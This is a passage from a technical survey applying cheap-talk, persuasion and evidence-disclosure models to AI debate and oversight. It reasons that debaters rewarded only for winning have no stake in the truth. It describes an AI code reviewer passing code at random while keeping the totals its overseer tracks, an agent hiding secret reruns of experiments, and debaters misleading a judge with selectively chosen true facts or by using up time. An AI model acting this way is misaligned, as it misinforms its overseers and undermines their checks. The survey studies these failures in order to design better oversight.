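Battaglini's published version (2002) shows that this works for almost any pair of biases, however large. Let the state θ be a point in a plane, and let the speakers want the actions θ + x₁ and θ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are arrows that do not lie along the same line. The judge asks each speaker how far the state lies in the direction of the *other* speaker's bias. If speaker 2 answers honestly, speaker 1 can move the action only at right angles to its own bias. Call that movement v. Speaker 1's loss is then

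|v − x₁|² = |v|² + |x₁|²

which is smallest when v = 0, so it answers honestly. The same reasoning applies to speaker 2. Every pair of answers corresponds to some possible state, so the judge never has to interpret a contradiction, and occasional mistakes by the speakers do no harm. With these squared losses, the speakers also cannot gain by colluding.

*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested the idea in the laboratory with two questions, each with two possible answers. Receivers learned more from two senders than from one, but how much more depended on how many messages the senders could use and whether each sender's interests matched the receiver's on one of the questions.

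The construction needs a state that can be anywhere in the plane. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, consider a policymaker who divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. One analyst favors education and the other favors the military, so she asks each about the item the other favors. If she hears that education needs 70% of the budget and the military needs 60%, no state fits both answers, and whatever she does next may reward one analyst for lying. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that if the possible states form a bounded region, large biases in dissimilar directions rule out full revelation. For example, if the possible states form a disk of radius 1, full revelation is possible only when both biases are at most 1 or point the same way.

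Even small biases can prevent full revelation if nearly identical reports must lead to nearly the same action as identical ones. When the possible states form a bounded region of the plane with a smooth edge, this requirement makes full revelation impossible unless the speakers' biases point in exactly the same direction. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, required equilibria to withstand many kinds of noise in what the speakers observe. He also found that speakers reveal only partial information, though consulting speakers with small and opposite biases is still worthwhile. Uncertainty about the biases does less damage. According to *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019), wherever full revelation is possible, there is also a fully revealing equilibrium that is robust to this uncertainty.

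### Debaters who only want to win

All of these speakers care how the judge's action compares with the truth. A speaker who wants a project to get 0.12 more than it needs will not claim 0.9 when it needs 0.1. A debater trained only to win has no such reason to limit its exaggeration, so it lacks the shared interest with the judge that cheap talk depends on.

The code in the earlier example is safe one time in three. A supervisor assigns one debater to argue "safe" and the other "unsafe," and each earns 1 if the judge picks its answer and 0 otherwise. Either debater can make any statement, whether or not the code is safe. The judge knows nothing about this particular code, so her decision can depend only on the transcript. The probability that she picks "safe" after reading transcript m is d(m).

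With a limited number of short statements, this is a finite zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem gives it a value v. The "safe" debater has a strategy that wins with probability at least v against any opponent, and the "unsafe" debater has one that holds it to at most v. The state appears nowhere in this game. The debaters have the same statements available when the code is safe as when it is unsafe, the same rule d judges them, and they earn the same rewards. The value must therefore be the same in both states, and if both debaters play optimally,

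P("safe" wins | code is safe) = P("safe" wins | code is unsafe) = v

The judge is right with probability v/3 + 2(1 − v)/3 = (2 − v)/3. This is at most 2/3, the accuracy she would get by rejecting everything without a debate.

The debaters might still choose different words in different states, but a judge who responds optimally cannot use the difference to become more accurate. If she could, she would be right more than 2/3 of the time, which the equation rules out. The argument holds for any rule d, including one she commits to in advance or one a neural network learns. More rounds and better instructions may change v, but they cannot make it depend on the truth. Rebuttals helped in Krishna and Morgan's model because the experts' preferences changed with the state.

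In Irving and colleagues' protocol, the debaters choose their own answers. Both could name the true answer even if the judge picked the winner by tossing a coin. But they would win just as often by agreeing on any false answer, so the reward gives them no reason to prefer the truth.

The reward can favor the truth only if something in the game differs between the states. Hard evidence creates a difference by giving one debater a statement it can make only if its answer is true. A check creates one by letting the judge's decision depend on the state as well as the transcript.

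A judge's own knowledge can have the same effect even if she knows very little. Suppose both answers are equally likely, and the debater with the false answer has to make a false claim to defend it. The judge has a one in ten chance of recognizing that claim as false, and the debater cannot tell in advance whether she will. Otherwise, she tosses a coin. The honest debater then wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time. If the false answer takes ten false claims to defend, each with its own one in ten chance of being recognized, the honest debater wins 83% of the time. A longer debate helps here, but only because the false answer then needs more false claims to support it. The advantage disappears if the dishonest debater can build its case from true statements or choose subjects the judge knows nothing about.

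### When lying costs something

Lying itself could also lower a debater's utility. Suppose each debater can assert its answer or concede. An unopposed assertion wins, and the judge tosses a coin if both debaters assert. Asserting a false answer raises the chance of winning from 0 to 1/2, so a debater with a false answer concedes if lying would lower its utility by more than half the value of a win. If the loss is smaller, both debaters always assert, and the judge always tosses a coin.

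*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's single-speaker model. Kartik gives three sources for this cost: penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying a report, and an aversion to lying. An AI system might face all three. Developers can spot-check its claims, a consistent false story may be harder to construct than a true one, and training for honesty might produce something like an aversion to lying. Training that rewards only winning could weaken that aversion.

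In the budget example, let the system claim that the project needs m, and let a false claim cost it k(m − ω)². The manager expects exaggeration and discounts for it. A system that told the plain truth would therefore get too little, so almost every system exaggerates, although she is not fooled. Where each state leads to a different claim, Kartik's general condition becomes

dm/dω = b / (k(m − ω))

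The claim is honest at ω = 0, and as ω rises, the exaggeration m − ω grows toward b/k without exceeding it. With b = 0.12 and k = 2, a project that needs 0.50 leads to a claim of about 0.56, and the manager subtracts 0.06.

This breaks down near the top, because no system can claim more than 1. In Kartik's equilibria, all systems above a cutoff, about 0.91 with these numbers, make the highest claim. The manager therefore learns the exact state in the lowest 91% of cases, whereas cheap talk with the same bias told her only which of two cells the state was in. The speaker's claims approach the truth as k grows. When k is close to zero, nearly all speakers make the highest claim, but differences in how they word it can still convey as much as cheap talk can.

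Gullible judges can restrain a speaker in much the same way. If there is a probability q that the judge believes every claim literally, an extreme exaggeration may lead her to spend more than the speaker wants. Kartik shows that this is equivalent to a lying cost of strength k = q/(1 − q). But it restrains only a speaker who has a preferred amount that the judge could exceed. A debater that only wants to win has no such amount, so with a gullible judge it makes whatever claim wins.

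Kartik also lets the speaker be vague or silent without penalty, which connects cheap talk with evidence disclosure. Suppose the speaker always wants the judge to believe the state is as high as possible. When lying carries no penalty, the judge learns nothing. As the penalty for lying becomes prohibitive, the speaker can still withhold information but cannot gain by misstating it, and unraveling returns.

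## Persuasion when the speaker chooses the evidence in advance

The code reviewer in the first example committed to a test in advance and so got more code deployed than was safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced this kind of game, called Bayesian persuasion, using the example of a prosecutor. Their method for solving the prosecutor's problem also works for other speakers and decisions.

### The prosecutor's investigation

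A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She and the prosecutor both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. She earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor earns 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

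If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with an investigation that has two possible results and the following probabilities:

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is guilty | 1 | 0 |
| Defendant is innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. All 30 guilty defendants get the result "guilty," and so do 30 of the innocent ones. A "guilty" result is therefore correct half of the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60 defendants who get it.

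The prosecutor says nothing false. The judge knows how often his investigation incriminates innocent people and that he designed it to win convictions. She can't do better than to follow the investigation's results, yet half of the people she convicts are innocent. 70% of her verdicts are correct, the same share as if she had acquitted everyone.

### When persuasion pays

An investigation can raise or lower the judge's belief, but her average belief afterward must equal her starting belief. Here her belief ends at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to the 0.3 she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so for any distribution of beliefs with the right average, some investigation produces it.

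Let v(μ) be the speaker's payoff when the judge believes in guilt with probability μ. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below 1/2 and 1 from there upward. An investigation with two results takes the judge to two points on the graph of v, and the speaker's average payoff lies on the straight line between them, directly above her starting belief. The most the speaker can get is therefore the height of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph, called the concave envelope. For the prosecutor it is

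V(μ) = 2μ up to μ = 1/2, and 1 beyond that

Persuasion pays when V is higher than v at the starting belief. At 0.3, V is 0.6 and v is 0.

With many states, the graph is hard to draw, so Kamenica and Gentzkow also give two conditions that are together sufficient for the speaker to benefit from persuasion. First, the speaker could learn something that it would rather share than let the judge act on her starting belief. Second, slight changes in her belief must leave her decision unchanged. The speaker can then balance an occasional strong result in its favor against weak results that do it no harm. When the judge has a finite number of actions, the second condition holds at almost every starting belief.

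A developer can change the shape of v by changing the reward. Suppose the judge states a probability that the speaker's answer is right, instead of accepting or rejecting it. If the reward equals that probability, v is a straight line and the speaker is indifferent between all investigations. If the reward is the square of the probability, v curves upward and full disclosure is best. With a starting belief of 0.3, full disclosure earns the speaker 0.3 on average, while silence earns 0.09. If the reward is the square root, silence is best, because it earns 0.55 and full disclosure still earns 0.3. These results assume the judge updates correctly. If the judge is gullible, the squared reward also strongly rewards the speaker for making the judge overconfident.

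A speaker's report often bears on several decisions at once. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI speaker and a judge who faces a list of yes-or-no questions. The judge earns a point for each correct guess, and the speaker earns a point each time the judge guesses yes. Suppose there are ten questions, each with a 30% chance that the answer is yes. With no report, the judge guesses no every time and expects to get seven right. If the answers are independent, she still expects to get seven right under the reporting rule that is best for the speaker.

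If the answers are related, the listener may gain something, because evidence about one question bears on the others. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the speaker's best rule removes at most half of the mistakes she would make without it. They first bound the total points that the speaker and listener can earn. A question whose true answer is yes yields at most two points, and any other question yields exactly one. If an average of three in ten questions have the true answer yes, ten questions therefore yield at most 13 points on average.

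The speaker can also guarantee itself a minimum expected score. It draws a second, fictitious set of answers from the same distribution and shows the judge both sets without telling her which is real. If either set has a yes for a question, she is at least 50% sure that the real answer is yes, and she guesses yes. This happens with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 on each question, so the speaker expects at least 5.1 points and the judge at most 7.9.

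### Whether an AI system is a committed speaker

Some institutions bind speakers in this way. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. They also point to medical journals that consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A speaker can never gain more without commitment than with it, so the prosecutor could convict at most 60% of defendants under any rules of communication.

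Researchers disagree about whether language models fit this description. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats a company that fixes a model's weights and deploys it as committed to a rule for conversation. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the right model, because a language model gives its advice after seeing the input and cannot bind itself to a reporting rule that outsiders have verified.

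A model with fixed weights is in the prosecutor's position only if the judge knows its reporting rule and whoever chose the rule allowed for her reaction to it. A developer allows for that reaction if it compares reporting policies by how users respond to each policy's known record. Reinforcement learning usually rewards one answer at a time, while the judge's habits stay much the same. In the code example, such training rewards each additional false "safe" until the word carries no information. Freezing the weights then preserves the strategy of an uncommitted speaker. A deployed model that works out in each case which report would serve its aims is also uncommitted, even though its weights never change.

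*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to remove the need for prior commitment by having the model explain its reporting rule during the conversation. But the explanation is also cheap talk unless the listener can check that the model follows the rule.

### When the judge can see only the totals

Partial commitment can take several forms. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the report follows the announced rule with some probability, and otherwise the speaker picks the message, much as in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) consider a judge who can see how often the speaker gives each grade but not how the speaker grades each case. A university that promised a certain share of A's cannot give everyone an A without being caught, but it could give the A's to the wrong students. Lin and Liu call a rule credible if the speaker cannot gain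 by rearranging grades while keeping the number of each grade the same.

Two examples use the prosecutor's numbers. In the first, 30 of 100 cars are good, and buyers want a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller promises to pass all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones. Any car sold earns the seller 2, while an unsold good car is worth 1 to the seller and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. The seller would therefore gain by instead passing 60 bad cars and keeping the good ones. In the second, a school with 30 able students out of 100 would lose by making the same swap, because it earns 2 for placing an able student in a job and 1 for placing any other.

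| Speaker | Total payoff under the promised rule | Total payoff if all 60 passes go to bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Used-car seller | 120 | 150 |
| School | 90 | 60 |
| Prosecutor | 60 | 60 |

The seller cannot fix this by choosing a different grading rule. Any grade that leads to a sale must contain a larger share of good cars than some grade that does not, and the seller gains by swapping good cars in the first grade for bad cars in the second. Buyers expect this, so no cars sell. The school's promise is credible because the school and the employer both gain more when the employer hires an able student.

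Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible for a speaker, like the prosecutor, whose payoff does not depend on the state. An AI code reviewer trained only for acceptance is such a speaker, so the result applies when an overseer tracks how often it passes code. But the reviewer has no positive reason to keep its promise. If careful review takes any effort, it does better to pass two thirds of the code at random. The totals stay the same, but a pass no longer gives any information about safety, and the overseer has to check individual cases to catch this.

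A speaker may also keep its promise about one investigation and then secretly run others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives an example in which a manager funds a project at level 0 if she thinks the probability that it is good is below 1/3, level 2 if it is from 1/3 to 2/3, and level 3 if it is above 2/3. The speaker wants as much funding as possible. If the manager's starting belief is below 1/3, the speaker's best test sometimes raises it to exactly 1/3, so she funds the project at level 2. The speaker is then tempted to run a second, conclusive test in private and show the result only if it is good. A manager who suspects this treats the lack of a second result as bad news, so her belief falls below 1/3 and she cuts the funding to 0.

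This is a problem only if she is unsure how many extra tests the speaker can run. If she knows the number, the speaker can use them all on uninformative tests and show her every result, which proves that it has hidden nothing. The prosecutor has no reason to run extra tests in secret, because the judge already convicts after a "guilty" result and no further test could change her mind after an "innocent" one. An AI agent that can easily rerun an experiment is in a worse position if its overseer grades on several levels and cannot see how many runs it made.

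### Rivals with their own investigations

Suppose the defense can also commission any test, including one that follows up on the prosecutor's. After a "guilty" result the judge is only 50% sure, so a conclusive test would free half of the defendants she was about to convict. The prosecutor gains from a conclusive test whenever the judge is about to acquit but has some doubt. Any remaining uncertainty gives one side a reason to investigate further, so in equilibrium the judge learns the truth. She could learn nothing from these opponents through cheap talk, but she can learn from their tests because neither side can fake a result or suppress the other's.

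This argument depends on the speakers having opposed interests. A second prosecutor would add nothing, since both would be content with the original investigation. It also matters what each side can investigate. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compare competing speakers with speakers who collude to maximize their joint payoff. They find that, in general, competition can produce either more or less information than collusion. The condition under which it never produces less, whatever the speakers want, is that each speaker can, acting alone, add to what the others reveal and so bring about any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together.

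Competition between speakers can fail when each can investigate only part of the question. Suppose a program has two modules and works only if they use the same data format. Each module uses one of two formats, independently and with equal probability, and the manager deploys the program only if she is at least 60% sure that it works. One reviewer, who wants deployment, can test only the first module, and the other, who wants rejection, can test only the second. If the second reviewer stays silent, the manager remains 50% sure that the program works, whatever she learns about the first module, and rejects it. The second reviewer can therefore guarantee rejection, so in every equilibrium the manager rejects all programs, including the half that work. If both reviewers could test both modules, she would always decide correctly. AI debaters with access to different files or tools could produce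 the same failure.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment that strongly supported Kamenica and Gentzkow's one-speaker model. Two competing speakers who took turns revealed more in total.

Collina and colleagues reach a favorable result with a different argument. In their example, a doctor consults AI models from rival drug companies. Each model's goal combines patients' recovery with a bias toward its sponsor's drugs, and averaging the goals cancels out these biases. Suppose that some weighted average of the goals is within ε of the doctor's own, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that any one model could tell her everything she needs. In equilibrium, no model can better achieve its goal by switching to complete candor, so the switch would not raise the weighted average either. Because this average is so close to the doctor's own goal, her result must already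 be within 2ε of the best possible.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this work to markets where providers tailor models to individual users, and finds that competition pushes providers to reveal full information. Neither result applies to debaters rewarded only for winning, because no average of their two rewards depends on the truth, whereas the objectives of the doctor's models reflect her interest in the patient.

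### A correct verdict from selected facts

Even if competition between debaters ensures a correct verdict, it doesn't determine which true facts the judge sees. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a system meets a security standard. The system passed ten tests, and any three are enough to prove it does. Supplier A's component did better than supplier B's in four of the tests and worse in six. A debater that favors supplier A can prove that the system meets the standard using only three of the four tests in which A's component did better. The judge will reach the correct verdict from genuine results, but will also think that A makes the better component if it takes the three tests as typical.

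Correcting her would not help the opponent win, because the other tests support the same verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that debaters can influence what a judge learns beyond the verdict by choosing which correct claims to make and how to frame and order them.

A skeptical judge could discount the three tests if she knew that the debater favored supplier A, but nothing in the security debate reveals that preference. If the choice of supplier matters, the supervisor can hold a separate debate about it, where the opponent can win by presenting the six tests that favor B.

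## Two opposed speakers and the rule for picking a winner

Opposed speakers reveal the whole truth when they choose their tests in advance and cannot hide the results. But debaters usually know the facts before they speak, and they show only the ones that help them. The judge then relies on each side to supply what the other leaves out, and she needs a rule for deciding between two selective cases.

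### An opponent in place of skepticism

Suppose the judge in the five-grade example is naive and estimates 3 when nobody shows her a certificate. If the only speaker wants a high estimate, she overrates work that deserves a 1 or a 2. Add a second speaker who holds the same certificate and wants a low estimate. The first speaker shows the certificate if the grade is 4 or 5, and the second shows it if the grade is 1 or 2. If the grade is 3, neither gains by showing it, and her estimate is correct anyway. She learns the correct grade every time without inferring anything from silence.

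The argument works for any starting estimate, because a wrong estimate is either too high or too low, and one of the two speakers gains by proving the true grade. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, used models of this kind to examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If the judge is sophisticated and knows what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary, because unraveling reveals the information without it. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not always enough. For example, two speakers who both want a high grade mislead a naive judge as badly as one would. Competition does protect her when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

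According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, this result assumes that in every state, some speaker wants the judge to know that state. The speaker must also be able to prove it. In AI debate, the zero-sum reward provides the motive, since a debater who defends the true answer against a false one wants the judge to see the truth. But the reward does not guarantee that the debater has a proof short enough for the judge to check.

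### When only the lie is easy to disprove

A weaker kind of evidence can be enough. Suppose one of five software modules is faulty. Each sound module has a log that clears it, so proving which module is faulty takes four logs. Two speakers know which module it is and have exactly opposite preferences about which one the judge should blame. The first speaker names a module. If the second speaker shows the log that clears it, the judge blames whichever module the second speaker names instead. Otherwise, the judge blames the module the first speaker named.

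If the first speaker names a sound module, the second can clear it and name its own favorite, which is the module the first speaker least wants blamed. If the first speaker names the second's favorite, the second leaves the claim alone. Lying therefore always gets the first speaker its worst outcome, so it can do no worse by naming the faulty module, which no log can clear. The judge blames the right module without reading any logs or knowing which module either speaker favors.

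Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, work out when rules like this lead the judge to full and correct inferences. They find that if the judge knows the speakers have conflicting preferences over her actions, the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little, because one of them will want to correct any mistaken inference.

Many claims in an AI debate are easier to refute than to prove. For example, a debater cannot prove in a short transcript that none of a program's 200 functions contains a certain flaw, but if the claim is false, the opponent can refute it by quoting one function. If the opponent quotes no such function, the judge can accept the claim, as long as the opponent would have found the flaw if it existed.

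### Who should bear the burden of proof

Sometimes neither side has any evidence to show. In Shin (1994), *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, an arbitrator sets the compensation that one party owes another. She can verify what the parties submit but not how much they know, so, as in Dye's model, unraveling does not occur. Each party reports only the findings that favor it, and the arbitrator's rule depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

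A case with two outcomes shows how such a rule works. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, its defender has proof with probability p, and if it is false, the opponent has proof with probability d. When neither shows any,

P(true | no proof) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (1 − d))

She should rule against the side that was more likely to have proof. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.5, her belief in the claim falls to 1/6 and she rejects it. She is wrong only when the claim is true and its defender lacks proof, which happens 5% of the time. If she put the burden of proof on the opponent instead, she would be wrong 25% of the time.

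Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares this procedure with one in which the arbitrator investigates for herself. Even if she is as well informed as the two parties are on average, she does strictly better by hearing them, because she can then allocate the burden of proof. In the example, an arbitrator who finds the truth 70% of the time, the average of the parties' 90% and 50%, must guess in the other 30% of cases and is wrong in half of them. Her error rate is therefore 15%, compared with 5% when she hears the parties.

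In this simple version, the advantage disappears if each party has a 70% chance of having proof. It reverses if she misjudges which party is better informed. An overseer of AI debaters could easily make that mistake, because the probabilities depend on the claim as well as the debater. A debater can often show a security flaw but rarely prove there is none, so the burden of proof should usually fall on the side alleging the flaw. If a new model is worse at finding flaws, the same rule will let more of them through.

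Other comparisons are less favorable to advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that relies on the most favorable evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. Neither is always better. The midpoint between the highest and lowest findings is a more accurate estimate than the mean if findings are spread evenly over a range, but the mean is better if they follow a bell curve.

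Dewatripont and Tirole showed in *Advocates* (1999) that advocates also have a stronger motive to look for evidence. Suppose searching for evidence on either side of a question costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. The judge leaves things as they are unless the evidence points one way only, and an employer can base pay only on her decision. A single investigator who is paid whenever the judge acts has a 30% chance of payment after searching one side and 42% after searching both. The second search adds only 12 points because the judge doesn't act if both searches succeed. To motivate that search, the payment must be at least 1/0.12, or 8.3. The investigator then receives at least 3.5 on average for two searches that cost 2 in total.

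An advocate who is paid only when its own side wins has a 21% chance of payment if it searches and none if it doesn't. A payment of 4.8 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the two advocates together earn 2 on average, which equals the cost of their work. A debater in AI debate is also rewarded only when its side wins.

### Five aspects and two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the best rule for picking a winner when the judge has time to hear only some of what each side could show her. In their example, a question has five aspects, each supporting either debater 1 or debater 2, and the debater supported by at least three deserves to win. Both debaters know which side each aspect supports. A debater can argue only by showing the judge an aspect that supports its own side, and the judge hears only two arguments in total. Glazer and Rubinstein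 score each rule by how many of the 32 possible states lead to the wrong verdict.

| Procedure | Rule | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only debater 1 speaks | It wins by showing any two aspects | 10 |
| Only debater 1 speaks | It wins by showing two aspects from {1, 2, 3} or both of {4, 5} | 4 |
| Both speak at once | The best possible rule | 5 |
| Debater 1 speaks and debater 2 replies | The best possible rule | 3 |

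The second rule works because any three aspects include two from the same group, so debater 1 can always win when he deserves to. It fails only in the four states where debater 1 has exactly two aspects and both are in the same group. When both debaters speak at once, the best rule leaves ten states in which each side wins half the time, and Glazer and Rubinstein count each of these as half a mistake.

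The best rule for a debate with a reply looks arbitrary:

| Debater 1 shows | Debater 2 wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 4 |

Suppose aspects 1, 2 and 4 favor debater 1. Debater 1 shows aspect 1, and debater 2 cannot respond with aspect 2, which also favors debater 1, so debater 1 correctly wins. Debater 1 wins wrongly if only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, favor it. It loses wrongly if the aspects that favor it are exactly 1, 3 and 5.

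Under this rule, aspects 1 and 3 are each a losing reply to the other. This is consistent with all the aspects carrying equal weight, because the judge also learns from a reply which other replies were unavailable. If debater 2 answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, the judge can infer that it could not show aspect 2, so aspects 1 and 2 favor debater 1 and aspect 3 favors debater 2. Debater 1 deserves to win if at least one of the remaining two aspects also favors it, which has a probability of 3/4.

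Every optimal rule has this feature. Glazer and Rubinstein show that a rule that makes only three mistakes can list at most eight winning replies. Five aspects form ten pairs, so in at least two of them neither aspect is a winning reply to the other.

People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine debating whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and they have time to cite one city where it got better. Half of one group of 38 chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another group chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners take a distant city as an admission that the nearby one would not have helped.

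The judge does not need to commit to the best rule in advance, because the debate has an equilibrium in which following it is her best response. There are also worse equilibria. In one, debater 1 shows the first aspect in its favor, debater 2 replies with the next one in its own favor, and the judge makes seven mistakes.

Allowing unsupported claims removes the mistakes. Suppose debater 1 names three aspects without showing any of them, and debater 2 wins only by showing that one of the three favors its own side. If three aspects favor debater 1, it can name them safely. If fewer do, any list it gives will include one that debater 2 can refute. The judge reads at most one piece of evidence. Without an opponent who could refute it, debater 1's list would be cheap talk and worthless to the judge.

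### Debates about features

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyze a general version of Irving and colleagues' pixel game. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer. They then take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds, and cannot misstate any. The judge updates her belief by Bayes' rule, as if nobody had selected the features, and the debater whose answer is closer to her final belief does better.

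If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them by itself, so the judge reaches the right answer whatever the other debater does. Both debaters expect this, so both give the true answer at the start.

With fewer rounds, the debate can end on a wrong answer. Suppose a system meets a standard only if it passes ten checks, the judge thinks it has an even chance of passing each one, and it has in fact passed them all. In a five-round debate, one debater can show five passed checks while the other reveals irrelevant features. The judge then gives the system a (1/2)⁵ chance, or about 3%, of passing the remaining five. Both debaters do best by giving that as their answer, even though the system meets the standard. The judge's estimate would be 50% after nine rounds and would reach 100% only after the tenth.

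She makes this mistake because she ignores how the debaters chose their evidence. If the system had failed a check, the opponent would have shown it. A judge who reasoned as Lipman and Seppi suggest could conclude from the irrelevant replies that the system had passed all ten.

Such an inference is harder when no single fact refutes either answer. Suppose the question is whether the number of passed checks is odd. The judge's belief stays at 50% until she has seen all ten checks, so in a nine-round debate either debater can keep it there by revealing nothing relevant. The supervisor could prevent this by assigning five checks to each debater and ruling that a debater who refuses to show one loses.

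Debaters can also use up time. Kovařík and Carey describe features that look like serious problems until someone reveals a second feature that resolves them. If raising such a problem takes one turn but explaining the resolution takes several, a debater with a false answer can keep the honest one busy until the debate ends.

They propose treating it as a warning sign when the outcome depends on who speaks last. If the judge would end at 0.8 with one speaking order and at 0.3 with the other, at least one of those answers must be wrong by 0.25 or more. A supervisor can run this test without knowing the true answer. A small gap proves little, though, since the judge in the five-round example ends near 3% in either order.

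### A rule that measures how much evidence each side has

Glazer and Rubinstein solved one small example. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study the general problem in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. The judge knows the possible scenarios and the probability of each. A scenario determines which arguments each debater can make and which debater should win. The judge commits in advance to a policy that gives each side's probability of winning for every pair of arguments. Both debaters then choose at the same time whether to make an argument or say nothing, and which argument to make. They care only about winning.

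Heckett and Conitzer define three models:

- In a *common knowledge debate game*, each debater knows which arguments the other has. The two may have different roles, and some wrong verdicts may cost the judge more than others.
- In a *common knowledge distinguishing debate game*, both debaters draw on the same pool of possible arguments, and the judge starts with no idea which of them should win. A policy's error is the probability that the wrong one does.
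- A *private information distinguishing debate game* is the same, except that each debater knows only its own arguments.

Economists often simplify such problems with the revelation principle, which lets them consider only rules that call for a full and honest report from each party. It can fail here because the scenario limits what a debater can say.

A computer can calculate the error of any given policy in time polynomial in the length of the game's description. Finding a good policy is harder. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free policy exists is NP-complete in all three models, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every game unless P = NP.

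Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a debate. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false." In some scenarios, debater 1 should win and can argue for either value of one variable, so the judge's policy must favor one of those values to guarantee the win. In the other scenarios, debater 2 should win by pointing to a variable that satisfies a particular clause, while debater 1 can offer only values that violate the clause. A perfect policy must therefore favor values that satisfy every clause, so finding such a policy would solve the puzzle.

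This result concerns perfect policies in the worst case. Heckett and Conitzer also show that low error is easy to achieve when the side that should win has many more arguments. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have more often come with higher or lower productivity. She believes that 32 past cases support one side and 8 support the other, but she doesn't know which side has the 32. She has time to check only four cases from each of two rival economists. Both can supply four genuine cases, so she can't find the answer by counting the cases they present.

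Suppose she instead ranks every possible bundle of four cases at random, publishes the ranking, and declares that the economist who submits the higher-ranked bundle wins. If any case in a bundle turns out not to support its side, that side loses at once. The ranking has nothing to do with the merits of the cases, but the economist with more cases has far more bundles to choose from:

C(32, 4) = 35,960 and C(8, 4) = 70

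Each economist submits the best-ranked bundle available. Each of the 36,030 bundles is equally likely to rank highest, so the weaker side, which has 70 of them, wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. Larger bundles help because they magnify the stronger side's advantage in numbers.

| Cases each side must cite | Bundles for the stronger side | Bundles for the weaker side | Chance that the weaker side wins |
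|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

By the same reasoning, if the side that should win has W arguments and the other has L, some policy has an error of at most L/(W + L), averaged over the scenarios. Neither debater needs to know what the other could say, because each always does best by presenting their own highest-ranked argument.

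If the economists know each other's cases, the politician can do even better. She highlights each bundle for each economist with a probability of about 0.45%, and a highlighted bundle beats any unhighlighted one. For every pair of highlighted bundles, she picks the winner in advance by tossing a coin. On average, the stronger side has about 162 highlighted bundles and the weaker side has 0.3. If the weaker side has one, the stronger side almost certainly has one that beats it. Heckett and Conitzer show that some policy of this kind has an error of at most 0.0035%.

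In this setting, the error can fall faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in W/L. With private information, no such general guarantee is possible. Heckett and Conitzer construct games in which every policy has an error of at least L/(2W).

Having more arguments can even hurt a debater who doesn't know the opponent's options. In one game based on rock-paper-scissors, the debater who should lose has one move and the debater who should win has only the move that beats it, so the ordinary rules give no errors. If the debater who should win can instead use all three moves but can't see which one the opponent has, it no longer knows which to play, and every possible policy has an error of at least 1/6.

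### When the better side has fewer arguments

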